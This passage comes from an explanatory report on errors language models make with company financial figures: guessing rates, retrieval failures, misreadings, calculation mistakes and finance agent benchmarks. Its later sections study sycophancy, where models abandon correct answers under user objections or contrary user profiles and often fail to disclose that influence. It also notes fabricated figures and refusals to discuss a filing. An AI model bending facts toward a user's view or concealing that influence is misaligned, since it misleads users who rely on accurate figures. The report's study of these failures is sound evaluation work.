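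If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. This is more than zero only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), so the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure at a penalty of 1, and more than 67% sure at a penalty of 2. Luna was right on 57% of the questions it chose to answer, so its answers would gain points on average at a penalty of 1 but lose points at a penalty of 2.

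Answering only the questions a model knows, and abstaining on the rest, would be better than any of these behaviours. On the rough estimate above, Astra knew the answers to 38 questions in 100, so it would have scored 38 this way whatever the penalty. A model can therefore be right on nearly every question it chooses to answer and still make poor use of what it knows.

Multiple choice also makes forced answers look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while one at a company's EPS to the cent almost never is.

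For most uses of company figures, the penalty should be well above 2. An analyst who can open the filing loses a minute or two when the model abstains, but a wrong EPS can spoil a whole valuation. At a penalty of 9, the model should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Of the five models in the trial, only Astra was right on more than 90% of the questions it answered. Someone making a long list of companies to check later can accept a lower penalty, because the check will catch many of the errors.

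### Guessing on general knowledge questions

The models in FinCutBench's trial look cautious, but on another test some of them guess most of the time. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which was made by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. It tests general expert knowledge, and company figures are at most a small part of it. The models get no documents or tools, and are told that admitting ignorance "is better" than a wrong answer.

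Another language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on everything would score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest lowering the penalty to 0.5 in a later version. That may suit a general ranking, but someone who needs reliable company figures has reason to raise the penalty above 1.

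Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly. "Guessing rate" is a better name, since it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest reasoning setting. Astra's lower rate did not come with a loss of accuracy, as it answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Sol.

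Models have improved much on the main score. Claude Opus 4.1 led the 2025 results with 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. In late October the company released version 1.1, removing the questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and adding new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Results from the two versions are not comparable, because most models score lower on the new one. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on it, with 79% of answers correct, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

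A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are usually right. The following table compares Fable 5.2 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which Jackson and colleagues placed among the models with less knowledge but higher reliability. The last three rows are calculated from the published figures, and the last row leaves out partly correct answers.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025 version) | Claude Fable 5.2 (version 1.1) |
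|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 16% | 79% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 22% | 12% |
| Guessing rate | 26% | 57% |
| Wrong, of the answers given | 58% | 13% |

Haiku's guessing rate was less than half of Fable's, but more than half of its answers were wrong. Fable guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were few of those. The difference between the versions affects the exact numbers, though hardly enough to reverse such a large gap. The lowest rates on version 1.1 also show that a model can have a low guessing rate without knowing many facts. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B is third with 8%, although it is so small that it can hold relatively few facts.

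### Why the two tests disagree

Applying Artificial Analysis's formula to the FinCutBench trial gives Sol a guessing rate of about 3%, compared with 92% on AA-Omniscience. Astra's rate is below 0.1%, compared with 51%. Astra guesses less than Sol in both tests, but both models' rates are far lower on FinCutBench.

The instructions may explain part of this, even though those for AA-Omniscience encourage abstention more plainly. FinCutBench tells the model to use IDK "only when the available information is insufficient", but the only information in the prompt is the question and its options. A model that takes the instruction literally could find the information insufficient nearly every time, even when it remembers the answer. FinCutBench also lists IDK as a permitted reply alongside A, B, C and D, which may make it easier for a model to choose IDK than to admit ignorance in its own words.

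The questions differ at least as much. Those in the FinCutBench trial concern events in 2026, and many include the date. A model can identify August 2026 as close to or past its knowledge cutoff even if it has no information about the event. In the original AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025, the year of the test. Most of the facts were old enough to be in the training text but so specialised that a model might not have learned them, and the wording of the questions would not reveal that gap. A question about a small company's 2017 revenue is more like these than like FinCutBench's, so AA-Omniscience may be the better guide for older company figures, even though it isn't a finance test.

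The model settings also differed. The Artificial Analysis figures for Sol and Astra come from their highest reasoning setting, whereas Li and colleagues used the lowest one available. They also ran the GPT models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in late October, more than six weeks after Artificial Analysis published its figures. OpenAI may have updated the models in between, so "GPT-6 Astra" may not have been the same model in both tests.

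Measuring how much each of these differences matters would require varying them one at a time, for example by giving the same model the same questions under both sets of instructions. Until that is done, users can't assume that either guessing rate would hold in another setting.

Results also depend on how strictly a test marks numbers. AA-Omniscience requires an answer to match the reference to its last significant figure. If a company's revenue was 28 million, an answer of 30 million would be wrong on that test but within the 10% that Shah and colleagues allow for revenue.

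### Testing company figures with an option to abstain

The earnings test by Li and colleagues, described in the previous section, provides newer closed-book results on company figures than the study by Shah and colleagues. But it required a number every time, so every miss was a wrong figure. Luna gave a wrong figure 48% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to fade, and 75% of the time for those published after its boundary. These results show how often a model is wrong when it must give a number, but not how often it would have abstained if allowed. Shah and colleagues' prompt allowed models to abstain but did not mention that option, so their results depend on what each model did by default.

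A user can fill this gap by adding one sentence to the questions in the do-it-yourself test: "If you do not know the figure, reply 'I don't know'." The replies then fall into four groups: correct figures, figures that match another quarter of the same company, other wrong figures, and abstentions. The second group is probably stale and the third probably fabricated. The user can score the replies by subtracting a penalty for each wrong figure, chosen to suit their work. Running the same questions without the extra sentence shows how it changes the replies. The test should use the same model and reasoning setting as the user's work, since results from another setting may not apply.

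Questions that have no answer, such as the EPS of companies that don't exist, are also useful. Any number the model gives is fabricated, so graders don't need to search for a source or decide on a tolerance. The company names should sound ordinary, and a search of EDGAR and the web can check that they match no real company. A few such questions are enough to identify a model that nearly always guesses, but it takes many more to show that a model rarely does. If a model abstains on all 60 questions in a test, its true fabrication rate on questions like these could still be nearly 5%. Its rate for real companies may be higher, because a familiar name can prompt the model to give a number when an unknown name would not.

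## Errors when the model looks figures up on the web or in filings

A model that can search the web or read a filing can report results published after its knowledge cutoff, but its answers may still be out of date. The model may answer from memory without searching, the search may return an old article, or the user may have supplied last year's report. Even the newest annual report contains old figures, because a 10-K shows earlier years' results in columns next to the latest ones.

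### One figure in six steps

To work out Example Co.'s P/E, a model has to find the right company, document, period, row and unit, then divide the share price of 60 by the latest EPS of 3.00. The correct answer is 20, and the table shows how a hypothetical mistake at each step would change it.

| Step | Mistake | P/E |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Uses a similarly named company's EPS of 1.50 | 40 |
| Document | Uses the quarterly EPS of 0.80 from a 10-Q | 75 |
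| Period | Uses the previous year's column, with an EPS of 4.00 | 15 |
| Row | Uses basic EPS of 3.10 instead of diluted EPS | 19.4 |
| Unit | Divides a share price of 54 in euros by an EPS in dollars | 18 |
| Calculation | Divides 3.00 by 60 | 0.05 |

Of these mistakes, only using the wrong period makes the answer stale. Ratios of 75 and 0.05 are odd enough that most analysts would check them, but 15, 18 and 19.4 are all plausible. A link to the latest 10-K would not reveal the period or row mistake either, since both wrong figures are in that document.

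The risk of error grows with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and mistakes are independent, it gets a six-step ratio right about 89% of the time (0.98⁶). Comparing five companies over three years takes 15 such ratios, and the chance that all 15 are right is only about 16%. Real mistakes probably cluster, for instance when a model misreads one table and takes several figures from it. The chance of an error-free comparison should therefore be higher than 16%, but a comparison is still much more likely to contain an error than a single lookup.

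### Four chatbots and 35 Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, collected real mistakes of this kind in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the companies in Spain's main share index, the Ibex 35, by how well their shares were likely to do over the next month. The chatbots could look up prices, accounts and news on the web. The researchers sorted the mistakes into four classes, shown here with some of their examples.

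| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG instead of Amadeus IT Group; used a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the data; combined 2025 EPS with a 2024 share price |
| Interpreting it | Treated a low P/E as a bad sign; turned a description of a company as "overvalued" into a P/E of 22 |
| Calculating | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56; replaced missing earnings with zero |
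| Managing its own work | Admitted that a company's return on equity was wrong but kept using the wrong figure; gave every bank the same score of 0.85 |

Checking the exchange's records would show that the price of 18.40 was fabricated. The EPS and share price from different years may both be genuine, so the user also has to compare their dates.

The example of return on equity (profit divided by the shareholders' stake in the company) shows that when a chatbot apologizes and corrects a figure, that doesn't mean it has redone the calculations that depend on it. The user has to recheck the final result.

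Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because, they say, these depend heavily on the prompt, the model and chance. Their list therefore shows what can go wrong but not how often. They report that the chatbots improved over the period, with better arithmetic and fewer hallucinations, but that all four classes of mistake were still occurring in January 2026. Without counts, readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement for both findings. Developers have also released several generations of models since then.

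The researchers advise users to have the model show its intermediate calculations, require a source for every number, have the model check its answer in a second pass, and have someone with financial knowledge supervise the process. They warn that a model can also invent a source or misread a real one. Asking for sources mostly makes mistakes easier to find. The researchers' own detailed prompt covered one company per answer and asked for the source and date of each input, but mistakes still occurred.

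### Whether correcting the mistakes paid off

The study also measured how much money trading on the scores would have made. The researchers prompted the chatbot in three ways. The simple prompt let the chatbot choose its method. The structured prompt specified twelve measures, including P/E and EPS growth, and how much weight to give each. In the third condition, a person reviewed the answer to the structured prompt and got the chatbot to correct its mistakes, so the results for this condition describe a chatbot working with an expert. The study calls this condition "chain-of-thought", a term that normally means a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

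For each chatbot and prompt, the researchers tracked an imaginary portfolio that bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. They also counted how often the chatbot correctly predicted whether each of the 35 shares would beat the index. The table gives the averages for the four chatbots.

| Way of asking | Monthly return above the index | Correct predictions |
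|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Structured prompt with human correction | 3.04% | 57.1% |

Human correction raised the return but lowered the proportion of correct predictions, by about three of the 350 predictions each chatbot made per condition. The portfolios used only ten of the 35 shares each month, so the higher return must come from those ten. Correction may have improved the extreme scores in particular, or a few of the chosen shares may have happened to do well.

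Ten months is too short a period to draw conclusions from the returns in the third condition. Those returns varied by roughly 4.5 percentage points from month to month, judging by the study's reported ratio of return to variation. With only ten observations, the 95% range around 3.04% runs from about zero to 6%. The four chatbots scored the same shares in the same months, so their results aren't independent tests. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call all four chatbots' returns in this condition statistically significant, but DeepSeek's and ChatGPT's would miss the usual 5% threshold under the stricter standard that applies to ten observations. The researchers urge caution because of the short period and the frequent changes to the models.

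They also conclude that official filings improve the forecasts. They uploaded each company's filings from the previous month, asked for a score based on those, and averaged it with the earlier score. Gemini's free version couldn't read attachments at the start of the study, so a fair comparison has to exclude it. For the other three chatbots, filings raised the average monthly return from about 0.2% to 1.0% with the simple prompt, but lowered it from 2.1% to 1.7% with the structured prompt and from 3.1% to 2.0% with human correction. Part of the decline comes from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long filings to the end. Without DeepSeek, filings raised returns with the structured prompt too, but still not with human correction. The study's examples of mistakes are more useful than its returns to someone who wants correct figures.

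### When the search misses the right page

Many applications that answer questions about long reports use a separate program to split the report into passages and give the model only the few that best match the question. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If the program misses the passage with the answer, the model can only guess, decline to answer or rely on what it learned in training.

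FinanceBench, published in 2023, was an early test of how well models answer questions about full company filings. Spörer (2026) reports in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* that GPT-4's accuracy on it was 19%. That score is now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the questions, including to test for sycophancy.

Spörer's own test separates the search from the reading. It has 2,967 questions about revenue, cash flow, business segments and similar topics in 495 annual reports from around the world, with six questions for nearly every report. For each question, a simple search program picks five passages of about 750 words each and gives the same five to every model. Another model then judges the answers and whether the passages contained enough information to answer the question.

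The 20 models answered 77.9% of the questions correctly when the search returned sufficient passages, and 12.0% when it did not. The search failed on 575 questions, about a fifth of the total, but those questions produced 48.9% of all wrong or incomplete answers. In the first version of the test, with eleven models, the search caused two-thirds of the errors, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025). The university concluded that models interpret reports well but are poor at finding information in them.

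That conclusion needs two qualifications. In the newer results, about half of the failures happened even though the model had the passages it needed, partly because Spörer added models that were worse at reading them. The finding also applies to a basic program that searches once for the model, whereas an agent that notices a missing table can search again.

The comparison with human annotators is also skewed in the models' favor. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4% and the annotators 82.8%, but the model's score excludes questions on which the search failed, while the annotators had to find the information themselves. Opus 4.6 answered only about one in eight of the excluded questions correctly. Including them would lower its accuracy to about 74%.

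Searching becomes harder when a question involves several filings. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fin-RATE* with 7,500 questions about 43 companies' SEC filings from 2020 to 2025. A third of the questions need a single passage, a third compare companies, and a third follow one company over several years. The table shows the share of fully correct answers. In the middle column, GPT-5 had the right passages and could also search the web. The last column gives its best result with any of five search methods, on a sample of 500 questions of each type.

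| Question | Human experts | GPT-5 with the right passages | GPT-5 with passages from a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single passage | 92.4% | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Several companies | 82.7% | 43.6% | 10.8% |
| Several years | 85.9% | 43.5% | 18.8% |

In 57.6% of the questions about several companies, the search returned nothing on at least one of the companies. A model given two passages about one company and none about its competitor can't compare the two, but it can still write a fluent paragraph that looks like a comparison.

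The best search method depended on the question. Searching by exact words found evidence from the right year in 94.3% of cases, compared with 74.7% for searching by meaning. Searching by meaning was better at finding passages about several companies, but it found them in only 23.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for exact words. An equal mix of the two usually did worse than either alone, because their results hardly overlapped and mixing them pushed good passages down the list.

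More elaborate search methods can make a model hallucinate more. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen tested GraphRAG, which first turns each report into a map of linked facts and summarizes groups of related facts. They report that it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but its hallucination rate by 6.1 points. The summaries may have contributed to the hallucinations, since they put another layer of machine-written text between the model and the report.

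For a single company, the surest remedy is to open the filing on EDGAR and give the model the relevant pages instead of having it search. If the model has to search, the user can specify the ticker, filing type and financial year. The results of Jiang and colleagues also suggest asking about one company and one year at a time and comparing the answers afterwards, so that a missing filing is easy to notice.

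### When the model has the page and misreads it

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models read filings without any search. They removed numbers from sentences in the 10-Ks of large US companies and asked models to restore them from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. For example, a model could calculate a missing growth rate from two years' revenue. The main set has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies.

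Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones should do better. But the test may be easier than ordinary work, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the numbers that three leading models, including these two, all classified as possible to work out.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value 97.8% of the time, so in most of its errors only the unit was wrong or missing, such as a currency or percent sign. Errors of scale are more dangerous, such as writing "$150" when the table is in millions and the correct answer is $150 million. Zhang and colleagues calculate that fixing scale errors alone would have raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 37.0% to 57.7%.

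Models also make errors with unfamiliar units. The 2022 report of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, gives revenue in crores (one crore is ten million). Spörer found that 12 of the 20 models answered a question about this revenue correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were among the eight that did not. On a question about revenue growth at Bajaj Finance, another Indian company, only two models were right, and six gave figures that the passages didn't support.

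A model with a low hallucination rate on such a test may still misread figures. Spörer's judge counts a number from the wrong row or year as an error but not as a hallucination, because the number appears in the passages. A P/E of 15 based on the wrong column of Example Co.'s 10-K would therefore not be a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate of the 20 models, at 0.08%, yet it answered only 76.6% of questions correctly even when the search had worked.

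Some apparent misreadings may be faults in the test. Only two models gave the reference answer to a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. That answer lists five areas where the company planned to grow, such as skin care and plant-based foods. The passages also named Unilever's three formal reporting segments, including Home Care. Spörer says the models that failed confused the two lists, but many analysts who ask for a company's segments want the formal ones.

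In rare cases, a model refuses to discuss a report. Three DeepSeek models refused to answer the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, refused 20 questions through its developer's service but answered all of them through a different provider, so the filtering seems to depend as much on the service as on the model.

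Most models do worse when they have to read several documents together. The 17 models tested by Jiang and colleagues gave fully correct answers to an average of 28.8% of single-passage questions, even though they had the right passage. The average fell to 10.1% for comparisons between companies and 14.4% for comparisons over time. GPT-5 gave fully correct answers to about 43% of all three types of question, but the share of its answers with factual errors rose from 15% for single passages to 29% for comparisons between companies and 24% for comparisons over time. Many of its other answers were accurate but incomplete.

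One model in the study reproduced two percentages for a company's revenue by region, 70% and 65%, but swapped their years, which reversed the trend. In another case, a model credited one company with its competitor's improved cash position. All these figures were in the filings, so searching for the numbers alone would not expose the mistakes.

To catch misreadings, a user can ask the model to copy the table's title, row label, column heading and unit next to every number. A reader can check "Diluted EPS, year ended 31 December 2025, in dollars: 3.00" against the filing in a few seconds, but with "EPS: 3.00" they must first work out which row and column the number came from. The labels also help when comparing companies, whose financial years may end in different months.

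### When the calculation goes wrong

A model can copy all the inputs correctly and still combine them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues grouped their missing numbers by the calculation needed to restore them. GPT-4.1 restored 91.1% of the numbers it could copy from a table, but only 77.8% of those that required combining two different measures, such as a profit margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such decline in the main set, where it restored 91.8% and 96.3% respectively.

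The researchers also report that the best models fail on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations, but this is based on only ten numbers, of which Gemini missed one and Claude Sonnet 4 missed two. A smaller set labelled by people had eight such numbers, of which Gemini missed two and Claude Sonnet 4 missed five. Complex calculations are probably harder, but 18 numbers are too few to estimate how much harder.

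One of their examples shows that choosing the calculation can be harder than carrying it out. An investment fund bought 90% of a venture that paid $62.1 million for a shopping centre, and the models had to work out what the fund paid for its stake. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. Their multiplication was right, so a calculator would not have helped, but they ignored the fact that the venture had borrowed part of the price. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the total debt at about $39.7 million by dividing the reporting company's share of the debt ($7.2 million) by its share of the property (18.1%), both of which were in the table. It then subtracted the debt from the price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gave the correct answer of $20.2 million.

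*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer calculations on Chinese market data. In one part of its 4,800-question test, models had to use a database of company indicators and share trading from 2023 to 2025. The 19 models scored an average of 79.8 out of 100 when they checked a statement against the database, 57.6 when they calculated an indicator, and 50.9 when they applied a rule with several steps. GPT-5 scored 88.3, 72.8 and 68.5 on the same tasks.

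Some of this decline comes from failed searches in the database rather than poor arithmetic, because the scores also count whether the model took its data from the right place. On the questions with several steps, GPT-5 scored 77.8 for choosing the right kinds of data but only 64.7 for choosing the right records.

Zhu and colleagues also planted errors in long financial texts and asked models to explain and correct them. They conclude that models explain errors better than they correct them, by 10 to 24 points depending on the type of error. However, two of the three measures behind these scores compare the wording with a reference text, so a good correction in different words can score badly. On the third, where other models judged the quality, explanations and corrections scored almost the same. The study is therefore weak evidence that models can spot errors but not fix them, although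 Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw individual cases of this.

Arithmetic errors are the easiest of these failures to prevent. The model can write the formula with its inputs and leave the computation to a calculator, a spreadsheet or a short program. Someone who knows the subject still has to check the formula, because software will compute it even if it divides an annual price by a quarterly profit or leaves out a mortgage.

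### Whole tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, built the Finance Agent benchmark around the work of junior financial analysts. Its tasks combine searching, reading and calculating. According to the *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 on 19 November 2026 with a score of 69.47%, at $4.83 per test. Gemini 4 Neon followed with 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.85%.

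OpenAI's o3 scored 48.3% on the first version of Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark, according to The Decoder. The rise in scores since then understates the progress, because the questions have become harder. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the older version with 64.37%, according to Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026). A month later, Gemini 3.5 Flash led the new version with 57.86%.

In the newer test, described in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the agent gets two hours per question and six tools, which let it search EDGAR, search the web, download pages, look up information in them, calculate, and fetch past share prices. Three other models grade each answer against a list of points. An answer that misses an essential point gets no credit, while one that misses only other points gets partial credit.

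In the June results, the best scores were above 70% for analysing earnings and for general questions about filings. They were between 45% and 50% for comparing companies' valuations and for adjusting reported profits, and no higher than 23% for building financial models and for analysing the prices paid in past takeovers. The last two tasks need many figures from many documents, and each step uses the result of the one before. Better models used the calculator more, while weaker ones spent more of their steps on searches that found nothing useful.

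The agent lost credit on one question for a reason other than a wrong figure. The question was whether Centene, a US health insurer, had to pay rebates to its customers in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe these when they spend too little of their premiums on medical care. The agent reported that Centene spent 86.2% of premiums on care in 2020 and 91.9% in 2025, and correctly concluded that it came closer to owing a rebate in 2020. But the agent added that some of Centene's local plans owed rebates in both years, and the expected answer was no. The agent cited a news report of rebates paid in Missouri, so its answer may have been more accurate than the expected one.

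Vals AI also reports a stricter score that counts only answers with every point right. In June, this score was 11 to 13 points lower than the main one, and the best models answered about 46% of questions perfectly. Partial credit is reasonable for a first draft that an analyst will review, but the stricter score is a better guide for a valuation that one missing adjustment would spoil.

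## Testing whether a factual answer bends to the user's view

A model can find the right filing, copy the right figure and still change its answer when the user disagrees. A tester can detect this by asking the same questions with and without the user's view. If the questions have a right answer, the tester can also count how many correct answers the model gives up.

### Counting the answers lost

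Comparing overall accuracy is not enough. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions neutrally, then answers them again while the user proposes a wrong answer to each:

| | Right with the user's view | Wrong with the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Right when asked neutrally | 66 | 14 |
| Wrong when asked neutrally | 4 | 16 |

The model changes 14 of its 80 correct answers to wrong ones but corrects four wrong answers, so accuracy falls by only 10 points, from 80% to 70%. Some of the 14 may have changed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A second neutral run shows how many. If four correct answers turn wrong between the two neutral runs, the user's view probably accounts for about ten of the 14.

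The test should include correct opinions as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a model that ignores everything its users tell it will get a perfect score. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,608 short factual questions to 14 models that anyone can download. On average, when the user gave a wrong opinion, the models abandoned 19.5% of the answers they had got right on their own, and when the user gave a correct opinion, they corrected 52.8% of those they had got wrong.

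Some testers object to every answer, right or wrong. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine, then told them they were mistaken. The models abandoned a correct answer in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Those rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but Jittham reports a fall of 6.3, so the figures need checking. The models also got only about 60% right before the objection, and guessing would get 50%, so the results are a poor guide to questions that can be answered from a filing.

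### Three kinds of pressure

Zhao and colleagues applied the paired test to finance. They used FinanceBench, where they gave the models the relevant documents, and Finance Agent, where the models had to find them with tools. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

In the first condition, the user objects to the model's answer, whether or not it is right, and asks it to try again. In the second, the user also proposes a wrong alternative. In the third, the user doesn't object, but the model receives a user profile describing beliefs or working habits that contradict the reference answer. Another language model wrote these profiles after it was given the reference answer and told to make them realistic and likely to sway an assistant.

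The researchers put the profile either in the prompt or in the result of a memory tool, which an agent uses to look up what it has stored about a user. As a control, they tried harmless profiles, such as one of a user who likes brief answers and reads reports in dark mode. Finally, they had a second model filter biasing information out of the prompt before the main model saw it. The table shows the share of correct answers, with averages calculated from the published figures.

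| Condition | GPT-5.2, FinanceBench | Eight models, FinanceBench | Eight models, Finance Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 87% | 84% | 52% |
| Harmless profile | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| Objection | 91% | 77% | 44% |
| Objection with a wrong alternative | 87% | 71% | 37% |
| Contrary profile in the prompt | 49% | 38% | 32% |
| Contrary profile through a tool | 79% | 51% | 37% |
| Contrary profile in the prompt, filtered | 67% | 65% | 43% |

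GPT-5.2 did slightly better after an objection, probably because the objection was justified whenever its first answer was wrong. Its score stayed at 87% after a wrong alternative, but it may still have given up a few correct answers and corrected as many wrong ones.

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell 38 points when the prompt included a contrary profile. A harmless profile lowered it by 4 points, so the contrary content accounts for about 34 points of the loss. When the same kind of contrary profile came through a tool, accuracy was only 4 points lower than with the harmless version. Filtering the prompt recovered 18 points, a little under half of the 38-point loss.

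On each test, seven of the eight models were more accurate when the profile came through a tool than when it was in the prompt. The exceptions were GPT-5-Nano on FinanceBench and Opus 4.5 on Finance Agent. Perhaps a model treats a note in the prompt as part of its instructions and a tool result as background.

### Whether the model admits the influence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model discloses that it followed the user's preference. Zhao and colleagues measure this disclosure in two ways, using a small GPT-5 model as the judge. The acknowledgement rate is the share of all answers in which the model admits that the profile affected its answer. The second measure, non-acknowledgement given error, is the share of wrong answers that contain no such admission.

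With the profile in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 26% on the first measure and 76% on the second. It answered 51 of 100 FinanceBench questions wrong, about 39 of them without any admission. When the profile came through a tool, the second measure rose to 90%, but the number of wrong answers fell to 21, about 19 of them without an admission. The number of wrong answers without an admission is more useful to a user than either measure.

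A low acknowledgement rate isn't necessarily a fault, because when a model correctly ignores an irrelevant preference, there is no influence to disclose. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless consider a correct answer less than ideal if it does not mention the profile, because the model has not been transparent.

The two measures also conflict in some cases. When the profile came through a tool, GLM-4.7 got 60% of the Finance Agent questions wrong, and 58% of those wrong answers acknowledged the profile's influence. That is about 35% of all its answers, but its reported acknowledgement rate is 15%. Unless the researchers calculated the measures on different sets of answers, one of these figures is wrong.

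### Where the summary and the tables disagree

When users only objected to an answer, the models lost an average of 6 points on FinanceBench and 8 on Finance Agent. When the objection came with a wrong alternative, five of the eight models lost at least 20 points on Finance Agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 62% to 36%. Zhao and colleagues describe the losses from objections and contradictions as "low to modest", which is fair for objections alone but too mild for objections with a wrong alternative.

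The paper also concludes that no model was robust to contrary profiles. On Finance Agent, however, Opus 4.5 scored 66% with the profile in the prompt and 65% without it. Its score fell to 44% when the user gave an explicit wrong answer. On that test, a wrong answer from the user hurt both Claude models' scores more than a profile did.

Some of the profile figures differ between the paper's overview table and its detailed table:

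| Model and test | Overview | Detailed table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FinanceBench | 62% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Finance Agent | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Finance Agent | 12% | 6% |

The overview also gives 45% as Sonnet's score after a wrong alternative on FinanceBench, so the researchers may have swapped its two results. If so, the correct score is 62%, and the eight-model average in that condition rises from 71% to 73%. The profile averages above use the detailed table. All three models lose many correct answers whichever figures are right, but anyone quoting a single model's result should check both tables first.

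Small differences in Finance Agent scores mean little, because the researchers note that the scores vary and give no margins of error. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 47% to 34% with a harmless profile, even though that profile should not have affected its answers.

### When following the profile is reasonable

An answer that follows the user's profile can differ from the reference answer without being wrong. One sample profile concerns Amazon's days payable outstanding, a measure of how long a company takes to pay its suppliers. The user's team calculates it as 360 times year-end payables divided by the year's cost of sales, without averaging payables over the year or adjusting for changes in inventory.

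Suppose Example Co. owes its suppliers 80 at the start of the year and 100 at the end, has a cost of sales of 900, and has increased its inventory by 50. The team's formula gives 40 days. Someone who averages the payables, adds the inventory increase to the cost of sales and uses a 365-day year gets 34.6 days. If the question specifies one of these formulas, the model should use it. If the question only asks for the measure, the team's own formula is a sensible choice as long as the answer states it.

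Another sample profile describes a senior analyst who has reported AI assistants for calculating Palantir's three-year revenue growth at more than 18% a year. The analyst believes the right figure is 15% to 17%, and can approve or reject AI tools for the team. The model should not adopt the analyst's figure, because the growth rate can be calculated from published revenue. Both cases are scored the same way, so part of GPT-5.2's fall in accuracy from 87% to 49% may reflect reasonable use of the profile.

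These scores also don't measure how often profiles cause errors in practice, because Zhao and colleagues designed every profile to contradict the reference answer. They work for Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but they do report that one of their own remedies failed.

Ordinary personal details seem to do much less harm. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared how often models agreed with users' wrong beliefs on law and philosophy questions, with and without personalization. Eight of nine models showed no significant difference on the philosophy questions, and seven of nine showed none on the law questions.

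Stored information is more of a problem when it points toward a wrong answer, even if the user doesn't mention it again. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemSyco-Bench* with factual questions and memories of past conversations. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 74.3% of the questions correctly without memory, but only 56.3% to 63.4% with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The questions were general, so the effect could be larger or smaller for company figures.

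### Investors who have already made up their minds

In a study of investment fraud, models' answers did not bend to the user's view. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on twelve possible investments. Three were ordinary funds, three were risky but legitimate, and six were frauds or had returns too good to be credible, such as 40% a year with no volatility.

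The user asked for an honest assessment in half of the 3,360 conversations and was already enthusiastic in the other half. The user then pressed the model in two more messages, for example by saying that other people were investing. Another model rated each warning from 0 to 5, where 5 meant an unambiguous warning of fraud.

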